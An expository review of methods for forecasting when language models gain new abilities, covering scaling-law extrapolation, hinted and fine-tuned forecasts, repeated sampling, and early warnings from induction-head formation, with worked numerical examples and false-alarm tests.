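If the size at which models gain an ability depends partly on chance, a forecast of it should be a probability. Suppose that 60% of training runs at a certain size would produce a model that can do a task. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that the next model will learn the task has an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, compared with 0.40 for one who gives 100%. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the correct forecast, so a mediocre score on such questions does not show that the forecaster lacked insight.

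Training one model per size can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and researchers train one model at each. They have a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, in which every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In nearly all the remaining cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

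When Zhao and colleagues lined up the counting results by seed, one seed gave a sudden jump and another gave almost a straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 seeds, but a researcher with only one seed could not tell whether it was typical.

Additional runs reduce the uncertainty slowly. After a single failure, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reaches about 97%, and after ten failures in ten runs it still reaches about 31%. Successes are more informative. If even one success in a small model holds up on fresh questions, it proves that a model of that size can learn the task, and it may give a forecaster some lead time before success becomes common. Researchers have also looked for signs that come before the first success.

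When a forecast concerns the best score by any model, the number of models trained matters too. If five developers each train a model with an independent 20% chance of learning a task, the chance that at least one model learns it is 67%. A forecaster who correctly judged that a typical model would fail could still fail to predict when the ability first appears.

### How much a forecaster could foresee

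If abilities emerge as Wei and colleagues describe, forecasters cannot predict them from the scores of smaller models. They could still use past benchmarks to get an idea of how many of the hard cases the next generation of models will solve, but they would need another kind of evidence to predict which ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters more reason for hope. On tasks where partial credit makes sense, forecasters could see progress long before the exact-match score rises, and on other tasks they could use enough questions to measure very low success rates. Many hard cases would then turn out to be ordinary trends. The onset test would have to sort tasks by the smooth score as well, and use an extrapolation of that score as one of its baselines.

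Zhao and colleagues' results imply that a forecaster could predict how likely a model of a given size is to learn a task, and how well a successful model would do, but not whether a particular run will succeed. If a good forecaster gives each of many onsets a 30% chance, about 30% of them should happen. Checking this requires many separate training runs, not just many tasks.

Each account may be right about different tasks. Multi-digit arithmetic fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation well, while the question task, where networks learn one rule or the other, fits Zhao and colleagues' better. Rescoring a model's old answers with partial credit can show whether a jump comes from the measure, and it takes little compute. Testing whether the jump comes from chance requires training the model again with other seeds, and ten more runs take about ten times as much compute as the first.

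## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller models

The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers first train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the planned size. This is trend extrapolation with computing power in place of time. It predicts the loss very well but is less reliable for scores on useful tasks, and most of the successful forecasts concern abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree.

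### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are the two that Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) describe in *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast used smaller models trained in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). The team fitted this curve:

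Loss = a × C^(−b) + c

C is the compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The prediction was very close.

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the team fitted a second curve:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

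Suppose a small model has a pass rate of 1% on every problem in a group. The negative natural log of that pass rate is 4.6. If this value halves with each tenfold increase in compute, it falls to 0.58 after a thousandfold increase, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56%.

The calculation requires a measurable pass rate. If a small model fails 100 times in a row, its true pass rate might be 1% or 0.001%, and the same curve would predict 56% for the large model in the first case and 24% in the second. Achiam and colleagues therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many attempts. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training ended. The prediction they graphed, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4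 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Neither forecast involved a hard case. The loss has no threshold to cross, and it falls in any normal training run. A pass rate that rises from 1% to 56% crosses a 50% threshold, which could matter a great deal to a programmer, but every model used for the fit could already solve the problem occasionally. Mueller and Rauh concentrated on their hard cases, but OpenAI made no forecast for its 15 hardest problems, where an ability was most likely to be new. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI's method could not work on those problems.

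The same report describes a trend that reversed. The "hindsight neglect" task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. In an example from lecture slides by LMU Munich, Michael can play a game with a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. Playing is a bad decision even if he wins, because on average he would lose about $819. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. Extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score. This is the only one of the three results that resembles an onset, and the report contains no forecast of it. Achiam and colleagues cite it as a sign that some abilities remain hard to predict.

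### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

OpenAI's HumanEval curve went straight from compute to the pass rate. The more usual method has two steps:

1. Fit a curve from compute to loss and extend it to the planned model.
2. Fit a curve from loss to the task score and read off the score at the predicted loss.

The Delphi models, an open series from the Marin project, show how well the first step, predicting loss, can work. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the series as 81 smaller runs and seven larger ones held back to test extrapolation. According to *About Delphi*, a description of the models by the hosting company FriendliAI, the Marin team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss that came within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. A learned predictor in *Meta Models* (2026) later had about half the Marin team's average error on the seven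 test runs, but it also predicts only loss.

Even predicting a large model's scores from smaller ones can require trying many combinations of training settings at each size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model of 268 million. No curve was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size. A curve appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256.

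The second step often uses an S-shaped curve:

Score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − m)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most that a model can gain above it, m is the loss at which half of that gain has arrived, and k sets the steepness. Take a test with four options, so that b is 25%, and let a be 65%. Two small models have losses of 2.5 and 2.4, and the developer expects the large model to reach 1.8. Two different curves fit the small models about equally well:

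| Curve | Score at loss 2.5 | Score at loss 2.4 | Score at loss 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2.0, k = 10 | 25.4% | 26.2% | 82% |
| m = 1.7, k = 6 | 25.5% | 26.0% | 48% |

No test of ordinary length could distinguish the curves at the first two losses, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show whether the large model will pass a 50% threshold.

Developers can instead fit the second step to other companies' models. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that the Marin team did this because its own models scored too low on the tests it wanted to forecast. The result is an observational scaling law, which relies on the published scores of existing models rather than on a series trained for the purpose. In another version, researchers extract one or a few general capability factors from many benchmarks and predict individual scores from those.

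Observational laws need little compute and cover a wide range of abilities, but the models they are fitted to differ in training data and methods as well as in size of training run. The laws help least with abilities that no existing model has, because there is no curve to reuse when every model scores at chance. The Marin team could reuse a curve for school mathematics because other developers' models could already do it.

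### Why multiple-choice scores drift away from the loss

Multiple-choice tests make prediction harder even when models score above chance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the result at each stage of the score's calculation correlated with training compute.

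A model's score is calculated from the probability it gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, after which only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The last step marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability, and this weakened the correlation further.

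The link weakens because the later stages also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets the other 60%. With more compute, models tend to give more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. If the correct option rises from 2% to 20% while a wrong one rises from 1% to 30%, the loss on the correct answer falls sharply, but the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

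These shifts do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score did not restore the link with compute either, although it had removed the sudden jumps in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. So a measure can change smoothly and still be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability a model gives each wrong option on each question. They are unsure whether this would work, because models that gave the correct option the same probability could give the wrong options probabilities that differed by several orders of magnitude.

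### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related pretraining loss to task scores. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five classes:

- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as models improve on the loss.
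- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- **Noisy:** the score improves, but very unevenly.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises steeply.

The 39% describes how well a simple curve fits results that researchers already had, not how often such a curve predicts new ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as the share of such laws that extrapolate reliably. A curve that fits well could still fail beyond the data, and a poor fit might have come from too few models. The breakthrough tasks matter most for the onset test, and they are among those the simple curve cannot describe. A trendless task might also turn out to be a breakthrough task if someone trained a larger model.

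To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on a common sample, and the choice of sample also changed the trend. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the sample came from C4, but training on C4 seemed much better when the sample was computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the sample reversed which collection looked better.

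Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and found that the trends differed on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who can choose the sample, answer format and range of models after seeing the results can therefore find a trend extrapolation that is easy to beat, or one that happens to be right.

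### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

Most people use a model only after post-training, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the compute used in the original training. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks.

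For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. They chose 98% instead of the best score so that a few outliers would not determine the result. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three covered three months each, up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to one period, then measured its coverage error on the next, which is the difference between the intended 98% and the share of new models that fell on or below the curve. This error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. The exceptions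 were MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, where too many newer models scored above the old curve.

On average across all six benchmarks, the curve did modestly better than a baseline that ignores compute and gives every model the same attainable score. The table also includes pinball loss, which is 0.98 times a model's distance from the line when it scores above the line and 0.02 times that distance when it scores below. The last row gives the skill score.

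| Forecast | Calibration error (average size of the coverage error) | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same attainable score at all levels of compute | 3.6% | 0.0062 |
| S-shaped curve | 2.2% | 0.0049 |
| Skill of the curve over the baseline | 39% | 21% |

The main test avoided extrapolation by staying within the range of compute covered in the earlier period. It therefore shows that the curve usually still holds three months later for new models of familiar sizes, but not that it can predict the score of a model larger than any before. Applying last quarter's curve to this quarter's models is a persistence forecast, because it assumes that a given amount of compute will yield the same score as before.

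### How good coverage can hide a new ability

Coverage measures how many models score above the curve, but not by how much. Suppose 1,000 new models take a mathematics test on which the curve puts the attainable score at 10%. About 20 of them should score higher. If 35 do, the coverage error is only 1.5 points, whether those 35 models score 12% or 90%. A new ability usually appears first in a few models, so it can have little effect on a measure that also includes hundreds of models without it.

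A version of Finley's problem arises here too. A line drawn at a score of 100% would lie on or above every model's score, so its coverage would be 100% and its calibration error would be exactly two points everywhere. That is slightly better than the curve's 2.2%, even though the line contains no information about the models. Pinball loss penalizes the line for being so far above the scores. If the models average 30%, the line's pinball loss is 0.014, almost three times the curve's.

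A new ability appeared in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the score a model with 13 billion parameters could attain on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. These are fitted values, and some of the rise may reflect greater compute, since training a small model on more text takes more compute. But a forecaster who held the earliest MATH estimate fixed would have missed almost the entire gain.

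The same pattern held in a further check on 2,400 models outside the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves generally remained above the best new scores. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the advance came mostly from models with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also checked 90 models for signs that leaked questions had raised scores on a 2025 mathematics contest. They found no clear evidence of this, though they could not rule out a modest effect.

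The paper notes that a new type of training could raise the attainable score at the same compute, and that its method would then show too many models above the curve. The method is therefore useful for detecting such a change after it has happened. To predict the change, a forecaster would have needed to know how better training would affect performance in mathematics.

### Proxy measures and learned predictors

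Several methods from 2026 replace the loss with richer information. Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, since a model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the steps of its solution. They built 80 proxy measures from these predictions and used the best-fitting ones to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's scores late in training, when it had used about 18 times as much compute as at the last checkpoint used for fitting.

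Across ten multiple-choice tests, forecasts from the proxy had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, so its advantage came from avoiding large errors. The proxies also followed smooth curves on difficult reasoning tests, but Patel and colleagues say they have not shown that their method can extrapolate scores on those tests.

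Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of other training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the run's past scores, and about 10% from detailed information about the loss.

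Hu and colleagues compared their network with each task's average accuracy in the training data, but not with a persistence baseline, which repeats the latest score in the run. This omission matters because that baseline would be hard to beat on tasks where a model stays at chance. They also give no separate result for tasks at chance, so the 2.0 points do not show whether the network can predict which of those tasks are about to improve.

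*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) includes a persistence baseline, which repeats the last observed value. In one example, Claude Opus 5 was given the beginning of a training run and a description of the experiment, and forecast the rest of the loss curve with an average error of 0.045. The baseline's error was 1.24, but the loss had already dropped from 11.2 to 8.7 within the first 8% of the run, so a further drop was easy to predict. The same model given only the curve had an error of 0.58, which is a more informative comparison. Knowing how the run was set up clearly helped, but the model was forecasting loss rather than an ability.

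*Before They Can Solve* (2026) comes closer to anticipating new abilities. Many models cannot complete a software task before post-training because they cannot yet use the necessary tools reliably. The researchers tested such models on material from other agents' successful attempts, and the resulting rankings agreed closely with the models' scores on real software problems after post-training. The sample was small, at ten pairs of models, and a ranking cannot show whether any model will pass a threshold.

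### Forecasts from models that score near zero

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested forecasts directly where small models score near zero. They made each problem easier by controlled amounts, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. They then fitted one curve to compute and the size of the hint together, and used it to predict the large model's score with no hint. In simplified form:

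Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × hint + β₃

Suppose that a small model scores 12% when given half the solution as a hint, and a model with ten times the compute scores 38% with the same hint. On this curve, z rises from −2 to −0.5, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5. If results with larger and smaller hints show that removing the hint lowers z by 4, the small model's z without help is −6, a score of about 0.2% that would look like zero on most tests. A thousandfold increase in compute adds 4.5 and brings z to −1.5, for a predicted score of 18%.

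Across the main comparisons, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for a standard curve fitted to the scores without hints. Two examples show how much the baseline matters. The last column adds a no-change forecast, calculated from the small models' scores:

| Large model and test | Actual score | Error with hints | Error of standard curve | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
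| Largest Delphi model, school mathematics | 25.9% | under 3 points | 13 points | about 24–25 points |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, competition mathematics | 12% | 3 points | 88 points | about 12 points |

In the second case, the standard curve predicted a score close to 100% because two scores near zero hardly constrain it. A forecast of no change would have been far more accurate. The hinted forecast beat both baselines in both cases. For Delphi, the hinted forecast used models with at most a thousandth of the large model's compute.

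These are backtests on models that already existed, and their accuracy depends on averaging out chance differences between training runs. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models with different random seeds. When they used only the original run at most sizes, the average error over different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that forecasters most want to know about.

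The larger gap is in testing for false alarms. The main results leave out every combination of model family and test in which every model, including the largest, scored zero. A forecaster who has seen only the small models cannot know that the large one will fail too, though Van Adrichem and colleagues call prediction trivial in these cases. Leaving them out selects on the outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma, and favours methods that tend to predict a rise. A fuller test would include every family whose small models score near zero and count how often the method predicts an ability that the largest model lacks.

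## Predicting an ability before it appears

Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to get measurements from models that otherwise scored near zero. Other researchers have trained such models on examples of the task, given them up to 100,000 attempts at a question, or looked inside them for a mechanism that forms before the ability does. This last method has given precise forecasts with a known error rate, but only for one simple ability in small models.

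### Training on examples of the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability will emerge using only models that still score at or near chance. They fine-tuned the models, which means giving them a short period of extra training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at an earlier stage than models that only see a few examples in their prompt, and that training on more examples makes this happen earlier still.

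The researchers measure a model's stage of development by its loss and describe its score with a line that is flat and then rises:

Score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. Loss falls as models improve, so a higher E means that the ability appears in a weaker model. They then fit a second curve, which relates E to the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

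E = k × (ln D)^α + C

To predict when ordinary models will gain the ability, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose that α is 1, and that E is 2.1 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.0 with 500. Each tenfold cut in examples then lowers E by 0.1, so E is 1.8 for a prompt with five examples. If the best existing model has a loss of 1.95, it still scores at chance when prompted, but the forecaster can estimate that the loss must fall by another 0.15 before the ability appears.

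Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curves to saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss met their standard for success, which was to be within 0.1 of the true loss.

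They then left out the more advanced saved versions of the models to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to beat chance had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used in the earliest successful forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. These estimates are generous, because a forecaster would not know in advance which forecast was the first good one. On GSM8K, a failed forecast came between two successful ones. Larger models were also known to have improved on all four tasks, so the test could not produce the most important kind of false alarm, a predicted ability that never appears.

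The researchers also made a forecast they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers predicted that the score would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, and estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss would greatly change the predicted model size.

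Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, support the basic effect. They found that most apparent jumps disappear after adjusting for how much models have trained on the task, including jumps that the choice of measure cannot explain. After the adjustment, MMLU scores start to rise in much smaller models. This complicates forecasting, because a developer can make an ability appear earlier by adding more test-like material to the training data. Snell and colleagues also saw an effect of training data. Their method correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would beat chance on MMLU earlier than the first.

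Using loss as the scale for these forecasts is also open to question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of a Llama 2 model further on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. The two copies reached almost the same loss on Basque text. The copy with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests within 2,000 training steps, but the other never made a similar gain, and a forecast based on loss alone would have missed this difference.

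### Counting very rare successes

To measure the small success rates that a score of zero can hide, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying until it succeeds, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Their estimate of the success rate is:

Success rate = r / K

K is the number of attempts needed to reach r successes, and r can be as low as 1 or 2. Stopping so early saves computing time but overestimates small success rates on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimates average about 0.7%.

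With this method, Hu and colleagues found steady improvement in models that an ordinary test would score at zero. They fitted curves of the same kind as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. For their most accurate forecasts they fitted each question separately, and used the loss on a correct answer where successes were too rare:

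| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Earlier research had treated Emoji Movie as an example of sudden emergence, so the method showed that at least one apparently hard case followed an ordinary trend. But the largest model used only about two and a half times as much compute as the largest one used to make the forecast, and it still failed nearly every time. The forecasts did not have to predict when the model would become useful.

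The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often for a tiny improvement to show. Some abilities also grew faster than the curve predicts. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, growth sped up as models got larger. Hu and colleagues could fit these accelerating curves afterwards but did not predict them. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

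One hypothesis is that a model may contain several methods for solving a task, one of which overtakes the others as the model grows. Suppose the negative natural log of the success rate starts at 6 for one method and falls by 20% each time the model doubles in size. For a second method, it starts at 20 but halves with each doubling. If the model always uses the better method, its success rate is 0.2% at first, 0.8% after one doubling and 2.1% after two, all due to the first method. Extending that trend to five doublings gives 14%, but by then the second method has taken over and the actual rate is 54%.

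Later evidence suggests another limit of repeated sampling. Taking many samples could accurately measure the very low probabilities in Baherwani and colleagues' models, but unless those probabilities rose steadily before the jump, forecasters could not use them to predict when it would happen.

### When opposite trends cancel out

An average can also stay flat while its parts change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in multiple-choice tests by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions first got worse and then better. Results on easy questions improved, got worse for a while, and then improved steadily. An invented test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows how this can produce a jump:

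| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| 6 (largest) | 70% | 38% | 54% |

Judging by the overall score, the first four models all seem to be guessing, but their results on both groups of questions are changing. The score jumps when results on the easy questions start to improve again and no longer offset the gains on the hard ones. Results on hard questions can decline, possibly because a slightly better model picks a tempting wrong answer while a weaker one picks at random.

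Wu and Lo use this pattern to forecast the jump by extending the curves for easy and hard questions separately and then combining them. The forecaster has to assume a shape for each curve. At size 4 in the example, performance on the easy questions is falling, and a straight-line extrapolation would predict a further decline. The forecaster must also sort the questions by difficulty using only information available before the jump, or the forecast will rely on the outcome it is meant to predict.

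In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) followed small models through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. On every test that required choosing between answers, the model scored below chance for a time before it gained the ability. Dong treats this as a possible warning sign that the ability is coming but has not established the cause. The result fits Wu and Lo's account, as does Lourie and colleagues' finding that performance on some tasks changes direction as the loss falls, but neither result tests Wu and Lo's forecasts.

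### A mechanism that forms before the ability

Fine-tuning and repeated sampling rely on a model's answers. Howe instead measures a mechanism inside the model that forms before the model gains an ability called induction, or in-context copying. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada", a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace", even if the name wasn't in its training data.

The mechanism consists of attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses at each point. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. When the model reaches "Ada" again, an induction head can use that record to find the token that followed "Ada" earlier and copy it. The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so a forecaster can watch for the previous-token head.

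Baherwani and colleagues provide evidence that the lack of such attention patterns holds an ability back. They took the patterns from the first saved version of a model that could do a task and inserted them into the previous version, which could not. This recovered most of the missing performance. The necessary patterns were usually spread over several attention heads.

Some of the timing is predictable even before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps until induction heads form depends mainly on two settings:

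Steps = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

Batch size is the number of passages the model reads in each step, and context size is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Its predictions correlated with the actual timing, measured in tokens, at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But it cannot explain differences due to the random seed.

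To predict those differences, Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language containing repeated passages. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the model. Howe's rule raised an alarm when the strength of the previous-token head, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.10. The rank correlation between the order of the alarms and the order in which the models learned to copy was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarms came a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, about 15% of the time it took to appear, and always at least 825 steps before.

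Howe used half of these runs to turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and meant to be right 90% of the time. In all of the other 15 runs, they contained the step at which the ability appeared. A forecast that was the same for every run would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps to cover all 30.

### Forecasting and detecting

A rule based on training loss ranked the 30 runs as well as the previous-token head did, with a correlation of 0.977 for both. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight to give this rule its best chance. But the rule detected the change as it happened, with a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came 25 steps after the event.

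The ranking alone would not have revealed this. If three models learn to copy at steps 5,700, 6,400 and 7,200, even a rule that always raises its alarm 50 steps too late ranks them perfectly. In all 30 runs, a team that checked its model every 500 steps would have seen Howe's warning before copying appeared. If the warning came only 50 steps ahead, the team would have a 10% chance of checking after the warning but before copying appeared.

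A published early-warning system can turn out to detect a problem only once it has appeared. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful behaviour that develops during fine-tuning. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the danger point were observed, four alarms came before the danger point, 16 at the same checkpoint and four after it, so the median lead was zero. Such a monitor may still be useful for stopping a run, but it usually gives no time to prepare.

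In Howe's runs, early improvement in copying itself did not predict when the event would occur (rank correlation −0.03). Only the previous-token head predicted the order in which runs reached the event, and did so early enough to be useful.

### Does the warning hold under new conditions?

Howe then held the rule constant, including the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within that interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The combined result of 19 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to nearly 100% for the rule's coverage. The tests therefore support the rule but cannot show that its coverage is exactly 90%.

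The fixed interval failed under other changes. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. Halving the batch size had almost the same effect. Howe then noticed that the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appeared, so he replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a final test at a new learning rate, this prediction was correct in all 5 runs.

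The proportional rule works under more conditions than the fixed rule but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval about 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. The proportional rule's interval is only a little narrower than the 1,750 steps the constant forecast gives for models with the original settings.

Dong found a similar proportion in larger public models. Dong fitted the ratio between the two dates on five Pythia models and used it to predict when six others would gain induction, with a median error of 5%. Using 200 randomly chosen heads instead of the previous-token head gave an error of 42.5%, about the same as guessing.

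The test on Pythia is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. In a separate check, Howe found that all five Pythia models gained the ability to copy between the same two saved versions, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies for models with the same settings. Predicting the same date for every model might therefore have worked nearly as well. Dong also had to estimate the exact dates by interpolating between saved versions. The result for OLMo-1B is better evidence, because its ratio was 1.244, compared with 1.241 for Pythia, despite its different design and training data.

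### Runs in which the ability cannot form

All 30 of Howe's original runs learned to copy, so they could not show how often the rule gives false alarms. Conflict researchers can check for false alarms in thousands of months without conflict, but AI researchers may have to construct cases in which the ability never appears.

Howe tested the previous-token rule for false alarms on two groups of models. Ten models were trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying brought no benefit. Five others had only one layer, too few for the mechanism's two steps. The rule gave no false alarms in either group. In the ten models trained without repetition, the head's strength never rose above 0.061, although Howe had expected the head to form anyway.

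The previous-token head had not formed because it was useless in this language. Apart from repetitions, the next token depends only on the current one, so a model gains nothing by looking further back. Howe designed a trap language in which the next token also depends on the one before the current token. In that language, a previous-token head is useful whether or not the model can ever learn to copy. The simple rule gave a false alarm in each of ten runs where copying could not form.

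If a forecaster applied the simple rule to ten runs that can learn to copy and ten that cannot, it would raise an alarm in all 20. Its precision would be 50%, the same as the base rate, so the forecaster could not use the alarm to tell whether a run would learn to copy. The alarm could still help predict when the ability would appear if the forecaster already knew that it would.

Howe repaired the rule by requiring both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same check. Improvement in copying alone had given brief false alarms in two runs. The combined rule gave none in the ten trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy, it correctly predicted the order in which they learned, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

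Across all experiments, Howe constructed 33 runs in which copying could not form, and the combined rule raised no false alarms in any of them. Even if we treat these runs as alike, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 11%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 72 such runs with no false alarms.

Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model further on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs with at most 26% repetition, but in four of the five with 28%. Runs just below such a threshold would be a harder test of a forecast, because they closely resemble runs in which the ability appears.

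### What stands in the way for frontier models

Howe's method requires a known mechanism. Researchers had studied induction for years and knew that a previous-token head forms first. Nobody knows of a comparable early sign for most abilities that worry developers, such as planning a cyberattack. An ability that combines many skills may have no single early sign.

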